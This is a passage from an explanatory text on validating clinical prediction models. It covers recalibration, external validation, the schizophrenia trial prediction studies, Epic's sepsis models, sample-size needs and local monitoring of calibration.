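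Recalibrating on too few patients can make predicted risks less accurate. In one of Ebrahim's scenarios, with an event rate of 10%, the risks predicted by TabPFN-3.5 after learning from 500 patients were off by 1.5 percentage points on average. After logistic recalibration on 100 more patients, about ten of whom had the event, the average error was 3.5 points. Recalibrating on 500 patients generally kept the error the same or reduced it slightly, and helped greatly where the original model was poor. It slightly increased the error when the model had already learned from 3,000 patients from the same population, because the original estimates were more precise than the correction.

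The surgical team therefore shouldn't set aside 40 of its 200 patients for recalibration. It can shrink the coefficients with the bootstrap slope now and recalibrate after operating on a few hundred new patients.

### Does calibration matter if the model only ranks patients?

Some models are used only to rank patients. If a hospital can monitor 20 patients a week and always picks the 20 with the highest predicted risks, a calibration slope of 0.6 makes no difference, because correcting it would select the same 20. The objection that calibration is irrelevant is partly right for this use. Even perfect calibration would not help the hospital much if the model could not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones. For example, a model that predicts a 30% risk for every surgical patient may be perfectly calibrated. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional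 Shifts* (2026) warns that a model with reasonable average calibration can have limited clinical value if its predictions fall in a narrow range.

But few models only rank patients. Once the software displays a percentage, doctors can compare it with a threshold or quote it to the patient. Van Calster and colleagues point out that overestimating the chance of a live birth gives couples considering IVF false hope, however well the model ranks them. The hospital also needs actual risks to decide whether 20 monitoring places are too many or too few.

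Calibration errors that differ between groups also change the ranking of patients. Suppose the surgical model predicts risk correctly for men but halves it for women. It would predict a 15% risk for a woman whose actual risk is 30%, and the hospital would give her place to a man with a 20% risk. The AUROC within each sex could still be excellent, so researchers would have to check calibration separately for men and women to find the cause. In the fertility review by Shahzad and colleagues, none of the 48 studies reported calibration within subgroups.

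## External validation: testing the model on other patients

The surgical team's 200 patients all came from one hospital in one period, so resampling can estimate the model's performance only on similar patients there. In an external validation, the team applies the model, with its coefficients and threshold unchanged, to patients from another period, place or setting.

Temporal validation tests the model on later patients at the same hospital. It is usually the mildest form of external validation, because the staff, laboratory and record system are mostly the same. Geographic validation tests the model in another hospital or country. A model can also be tested in a different kind of care, such as a district hospital if it was developed at a university hospital. Randomly splitting one dataset isn't external validation, because the two parts differ only by chance.

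If the surgical team's own hospital is the only one that will use the model, the most relevant test is on next year's patients there. Another hospital needs evidence from patients like its own.

A model's performance can also depend on the type of hospital where it is tested. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialised cancer centres, 26% of the patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the others.

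### Why performance changes without overfitting

A model can rank patients less well at a new hospital even if every risk it predicts is correct. Suppose half the patients at hospital A have a 10% risk of a complication and half have a 50% risk. At hospital B, half have a 20% risk and half have a 40% risk. The complication rate is 30% at both, and the model gives every patient the right risk. Its AUROC is 0.74 at A and 0.62 at B, because the patients at B differ less in risk.

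The same thing happens within a single health system. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of the visits ended without admission, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Including so many low-risk patients makes it easier to rank patients by risk.

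Event rates can also differ for reasons that the predictors don't capture, such as better anaesthesia or nursing. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report how it performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland:

| | Start of period (2001) | End of period (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed death rate | 4.1% | 2.8% |
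| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.73 | 0.37 |

By 2011, the predicted risks were nearly three times too high on average. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 and showed no steady decline.

Hospitals may record the same predictor differently. In another ovarian tumour study, individual clinicians recorded between roughly 0% and 20% of their patients as using hormonal therapy. They disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy, and some asked about it more thoroughly than others.

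More careful measurement at the new hospital can also make a model less accurate. Suppose a share λ of a predictor's variance in the original data reflects real differences between patients and the rest is measurement error. In a model with one predictor, the error shrinks the fitted coefficient to about λ times its correct value. If λ is 0.8 and the new hospital measures the predictor perfectly, the calibration slope there will be about 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the predicted risks will be too close to the average. With several predictors, the coefficients may also be wrong relative to one another, which can make the model worse at ranking patients by risk.

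A model may even have learned to recognise the hospital's procedures. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture patients with others of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the patients on variables such as the scanner and the urgency of the request, it fell to 0.52. Much of the model's apparent performance therefore depended on how that hospital system handled its patients.

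The definition of the outcome can also vary. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85 with the definition for public health surveillance, 0.89 with the usual research definition and 0.94 with one for hospital quality reporting. Changing the definition in a validation can therefore raise or lower the score even when the model and the patients stay the same.

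Finally, treatment can make a correct prediction look wrong. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 surgical patients each have a 40% risk of a complication under ordinary care. Their surgeons therefore monitor them closely, which prevents half of the complications. About 20 patients have a complication instead of 40, so the model appears to have predicted twice the actual risk.

### Five schizophrenia trials

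*Why Validation Matters* (Chekroud, 2018) compared internal and external validation using data on 1,511 patients from five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. The trials had similar protocols, used the same symptom scale and measured outcomes after four weeks. The models used 125 predictors recorded before treatment, including symptom ratings, vital signs and blood tests, to predict whether a patient's symptom score would fall by at least 25%.

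*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) reports the full study, which covered 1,513 patients and 217 predictors, including interactions between treatment and other characteristics. The main outcome was remission, meaning that a set of core symptoms had become mild or disappeared. Both analyses used the elastic net, a penalised regression. The table gives the range of balanced accuracies, where guessing scores 50%.

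| Patients used for testing | 2018 abstract: 25% improvement | 2024 paper: remission |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients used for fitting | 74.6–100% | 66–77% (mean 72%) |
| The other half of the same trial | 48–60.6% | Not reported in the main paper |
| The same trial, by ten-fold cross-validation | 50–73.7% | 56–67% (mean 60%) |
| Each of the other four trials | 50.5–54.2% (average for each model) | 48–61% (mean 54%) |
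| The fifth trial, after fitting to the other four | 48.9–58.7% | 50–58% (mean 54%) |

In the 2024 paper, three of the five models, each fitted to one trial, did better than chance under cross-validation. When the researchers applied each model to the other four trials, only three of the 20 combinations beat chance. Models fitted to four trials had more patients and more variety to learn from, but they beat chance on only two of the five trials left out. The pattern was the same with other definitions of the outcome and with random forests, although the random forests overfitted the training patients even more.

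Chekroud and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- The patients may have differed too much. One trial enrolled adults in their first episode, two enrolled adults with chronic illness, one enrolled older adults and one enrolled teenagers. Remission rates ranged from 24% to 47%.
- The trials may not have collected enough data, or the right kind. The predictors did not include social circumstances, for example, which had helped to predict outcomes in earlier research.
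- Outcomes may depend on the context, such as how a trial recruits and treats its patients. A model fitted to one trial can't account for features that every patient in that trial shares.

The first explanation is incomplete, because models hardly transferred even between the most similar trials. The three successful combinations all involved trials of adults, but they did not consistently succeed when the outcome was defined differently.

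The 2018 results suggest that much of the problem was already present within each trial, although the paper's abstract concludes that the models are "highly context-dependent". Models fitted to half of a trial scored only 48% to 60.6% on the other half, where recruitment and treatment were the same. In an interview for Psychiatric News' *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance*, Chekroud compared small prediction studies to phase 1 drug trials, in which, as doctors know, many promising drugs fail.

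### Different trials or too many predictors?

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, argue that the failure could be due to too many useless predictors, even if the trials did not differ. They obtained data from 18 placebo-controlled trials of two related drugs, including the five that Chekroud's team had used. The 18 trials had 4,634 participants with a recorded outcome. They kept only 33 predictors: 30 symptom ratings, age, sex and whether the patient received a drug or placebo.

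They first mixed patients from all the trials and drew training sets of 1,032 to 1,414 people, the same sizes as in Chekroud's four-trial analysis. Because the training and test patients came from the same mixture, differences between trials could not cause poor results. They then added columns of random numbers until there were as many predictors as in Chekroud's analysis.

| Model | 33 predictors | 33 predictors plus noise |
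|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 58% | 54% (184 noise predictors) |
| Random forest | 61% | 53% (104 noise predictors) |

The noise lowered the elastic net's balanced accuracy to 54%, the same figure that Chekroud and colleagues had found. A combination of five model types, using only the 33 predictors, reached 60% after training on 384 patients and 63% after training on 4,384.

A penalty can remove useless predictors only if they are distinguishable from useful ones. In simulations by Hieronymus and colleagues, an elastic net fitted to 400 cases reached 94% of the best possible performance when ten predictors each had a correlation of 0.35 with the outcome and another 90 were noise. With 50 weak predictors, each with a correlation of 0.05, and 450 noise predictors, it reached only 41%, even with 1,600 cases. Cutting the noise predictors to 150 raised this to 57%. Hieronymus and colleagues infer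 that strong, simple predictors of recovery probably don't exist among the usual trial measurements, because somebody would already have found them.

Their experiment shows that useless predictors alone can produce scores as low as Chekroud's, but not that they were the only cause. The cross-validated models in the *Science* paper also had 217 predictors, and each was fitted to one trial instead of four. If useless predictors were the only cause, these models should have done no better than the models fitted to four trials, but they averaged 60%, compared with 54% for the four-trial models.

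Selection could explain part of those six points, because Chekroud and colleagues chose the best of 400 penalty settings by cross-validation and reported its performance on the same folds. If the settings were equally good and their scores had a correlation of 0.9, the earlier formula for choosing the best of several models would give inflation of roughly 2 points in the largest trial and 5 in the smallest. The rest could be chance or patterns specific to one trial.

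The individual trials are too small to settle the dispute. The trial of older adults had 99 patients, 24 of whom went into remission, so its balanced accuracy has a margin of error of up to about 11 percentage points. Hieronymus and colleagues found that all five of Chekroud's elastic net results were compatible with their own models, with and without the noise predictors. Two of the five random forest results were worse than expected without the noise predictors.

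Hieronymus and colleagues also left out each of their 18 trials in turn. The results for 16 of them were within the range expected from chance, which suggests that differences between these trials mattered little. But all 18 came from the development programmes for two drugs, so they are weaker evidence of how the model would perform in ordinary clinics. The team also used preliminary analyses to help choose the 33 predictors and tuned its combined model on all the placebo-controlled trials, which may have raised the scores slightly.

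Three further trials provide a cleaner test because the team used them for neither tuning nor training. Balanced accuracy on these trials rose from 63% to 68% as the training set grew. The trials had no placebo group and fewer dropouts, so their outcomes may have been easier to predict.

The original failure therefore probably came mainly from using too many weak or useless predictors, though differences between trials may have contributed. Hieronymus and colleagues say that even the improved models are far from clinically useful. Some of the models' success may also be trivial, since a patient whose symptoms are already close to the remission cutoff needs to improve only a little to reach it.

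### Models that did transfer

Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, had more success with two very different groups: a trial sample of 594 people with established schizophrenia and a European sample of 323 people in their first episode of psychosis. The models used 91 predictors, including two cognitive tests, to predict outcomes after three months.

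| Remission model built on | Cross-validation | Test in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Established schizophrenia | 69.0% | 63.5% |
| First episode | 62.4% | 65.7% |

These models transferred even though remission rates were 30.5% in one group and 67.8% in the other. Counting the scarcer outcome, the first group had only about two events per predictor and the second only about one. A model can therefore transfer despite a low ratio if enough of the predictors are informative.

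The choice of outcome mattered a lot. The same researchers could not transfer a model for a 25% reduction in symptoms, the outcome in Chekroud's 2018 abstract. A change in symptoms is harder to predict than remission, which depends on how ill a patient is at the end and so is partly predictable from how ill they were at the start. But starting severity can't fully explain the remission model's accuracy, because the model from the established group still had a balanced accuracy of 60% to 62% among patients of middling severity.

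Ranking patients well also didn't guarantee accurate risk estimates. When Coutts and colleagues tested the model for established schizophrenia on first-episode patients, the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the observed rates grew from 16 to 23 percentage points. When they tested the first-episode model on patients with established schizophrenia, the gap stayed at 18 points.

A model gave more consistent results on a simpler task, estimating the severity of depression. *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health* (Richter, Emden and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 3,021 people with depression or a related disorder in ten European research and clinical settings. The model used five characteristics, including everyday functioning and neuroticism. In nine external samples, the correlation between estimated and actual severity ranged from 0.48 to 0.73.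 Because the model didn't predict how people would respond to treatment, its success doesn't contradict Chekroud's results.

### How far performance usually falls

An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing, so a fall from 0.70 to 0.60 is larger than it looks. *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?* measures the loss relative to guessing:

loss of discrimination = (AUROC at development − AUROC at validation) / (AUROC at development − 0.5)

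By this measure, the model has lost half of its discrimination.

The largest collection that Van Calster and colleagues cite covers 104 models for cardiovascular disease. The models' median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in external data, a loss of 46% of the amount above 0.5, the value expected by chance. The external data came from clinical trials, which tend to enrol patients who are similar to one another. After the researchers adjusted for this, the median was 0.68, so the mix of patients explained about a third of the fall. The remaining two-thirds would include optimism in the original figures and other differences between the datasets.

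Some models lose much less. *A Prediction Model for Risk of Death in Kidney Transplant Recipients* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.80 at development and between 0.66 and 0.79 in external groups from several countries, a loss of 3% to 47% of its margin above chance (0.5). The lowest external AUROC is imprecise, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.77.

Validation results also seem to depend on who does the testing. In the 2014 review *External validation of multivariable prediction models*, the average AUROC was 0.78 when a model's developers took part in the validation and 0.72 when independent researchers did it. The two groups tested different models, so the gap isn't a direct measure of bias. Developers may have chosen more favourable datasets or published only the better results, but they may also have chosen patients who suited the model's intended use.

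### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* reports a pooled external AUROC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), individual external results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

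One likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as predictors, although doctors often order them because they already suspect an infection.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had retrained the model on its own earlier patients.

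| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better everywhere than the old one, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. But Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. Even with locally chosen thresholds, between three-quarters and seven-eighths of flagged visits were false alarms.

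Testing one fixed model in four new places would probably have produced less favourable results than these. Each health system tested its own retrained version on its own later patients, which is temporal validation. The analysis also left out 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available. MetroHealth's high AUROC may partly reflect its many short visits, which probably included many patients at very low risk.

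Dutta and colleagues tested another locally trained copy of the second version. At a score chosen to balance sensitivity and specificity, it caught 82% of the cases that met the usual research definition of sepsis, and 11% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis. The AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered a lactate test, a common step when sepsis is suspected. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants earlier warnings. Wong and colleagues found a smaller fall, of about 0.02, when they compared the model with the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

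As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations still used the first.

### How many events and how many hospitals

Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. In the 2014 review, 48% of the validation datasets had fewer than 100 events.

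The observed-to-expected ratio shows what these numbers achieve. For an event rate π, the standard error of its logarithm is approximately

√( (1 − π) / number of events )

If the surgical model's predicted risks are right on average and 30% of patients have a complication, the 95% intervals are:

| Events | Patients | Interval around a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | 0.62–1.61 |
| 100 | 333 | 0.85–1.18 |
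| 200 | 667 | 0.89–1.12 |

With 12 events, the team could not rule out that the actual complication rate is 60% higher than the model predicts.

Adding patients from one hospital helps researchers estimate the model's accuracy more precisely at that hospital only. If AUROCs vary between hospitals around an average of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.04, about 95% of hospitals will have an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83. Researchers need data from many hospitals to estimate that range, even if they have a million patients from one hospital.

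*Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* shows how widely a model's performance can vary between groups of patients. The researchers tested a model by Wang and colleagues on 24 groups. Its average AUROC was 0.77, but its AUROC in a new group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87. Van Calster and colleagues also report its observed-to-expected ratio, which could be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89, so a hospital adopting the model could not know whether the predicted risks would be far too high or far too low. The 4C Mortality Score performed more consistently, with an average AUROC of 0.80 and a range of 0.72 to 0.86, although only six groups had the data to test it.

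Developers with data from several hospitals can estimate how much a model's performance varies between hospitals before they publish. They leave out one hospital at a time, repeat the whole model-building procedure on the others, and test the resulting model on the hospital left out. Statisticians call this internal–external cross-validation. Chekroud's analysis, which used four trials to predict the fifth, is an example.

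External validation can be impossible when a model's report is incomplete or the available data lack some of its predictors. For these reasons, *External validation of prognostic models predicting pre-eclampsia* could test only 24 of 131 published models. Some researchers test a model without the missing predictor. *Clinical Prediction Models Incorporating Blood Test Trend for Cancer Detection* describes a British test of ColonFlag, a bowel cancer model, that left out one of its blood measurements. The result was similar to that of another British study, but it applies only to the reduced model.

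Developers often simplify a regression into a points system, but nobody can check the calibration of a score without a way to convert the points into a predicted risk. The 2014 review found 62 models in this form, and the developers had provided a conversion for only nine of them.

### Is any model ever "validated"?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. They would drop the phrase "externally valid". A validation study tests a model in one place and period, on one group of patients, and good results there don't guarantee good results elsewhere.

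They also criticise two common criteria for calling a model validated. One is that its AUROC exceeds a target such as 0.7 or 0.8. The other is that the confidence interval from the new data includes the original AUROC. A bad model is more likely to meet the second criterion in a smaller study, because the interval is wider. With only 12 events, the interval could extend about 0.15 either way, so a model's AUROC could fall from 0.85 to 0.72 and the model would still pass.

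Some journals require every paper that develops a model to include an external validation. Van Calster and colleagues question this rule because a team could try several datasets and report the most favourable one. Chekroud and colleagues want readers to be sceptical of any model without an independent test. An independent test is valuable, but the developers should name the dataset before they see the result, or let somebody else run the test.

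Even if no model should be called "validated", some are less uncertain than others. Van Calster and colleagues accept that good, consistent results from tens of varied locations would be important and reassuring. A model with such results would still need a local check, but a hospital would have much better reasons to try it than a model with one internal accuracy figure. Asking where, when and in whom a model has worked is therefore more useful than asking whether it has been validated.

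### Local updating and monitoring

Before using a model, a hospital can run it silently, which means storing its predictions without showing them to doctors. This tests the model with the hospital's own patients, equipment and definitions, without affecting anyone's treatment. Dutta and colleagues ran a silent test for more than five months.

If a model ranks patients well but predicts the wrong risks, recalibration may be enough. The simplest version multiplies every predicted risk by one number. For EuroSCORE in 2011, that number would have been 2.8/7.6, or 0.37. *Risk prediction in patients with heart failure with preserved ejection fraction* (2026) describes the same kind of correction for differences in average risk between regions and studies.

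Correcting a model once doesn't keep it accurate indefinitely. Van Calster and colleagues describe models for predicting kidney injury that researchers developed on American veterans treated in 2003 and tested on patients treated up to 2012. The AUROCs stayed at roughly 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk, whatever type of algorithm they used.

Hospitals therefore need to monitor calibration as well as discrimination. Dutta and colleagues measured the AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve every week and found no decline in either. The AUROC would not have revealed the growing error in EuroSCORE or the kidney models.

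A hospital can detect a change sooner if it has more events. If the surgical hospital sees 200 patients a year, its model should predict about 15 complications per quarter. If only five or six occurred, an error as large as EuroSCORE's in 2011, the team could notice within three months. Even after a full year, a model that was right on average could have an observed-to-expected ratio anywhere from about 0.81 to 1.24, so the team could easily miss a 10% error.

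Monitoring the model becomes harder once doctors act on its predictions. If closer care prompted by the model prevents half of the complications in high-risk patients, the observed-to-expected ratio falls. A team that automatically recalibrated the model would lower those patients' predicted risks, and surgeons might stop giving closer care to the people who benefited most. To avoid this, the hospital needs to record who received extra care because of the model and account for that care before recalibrating.
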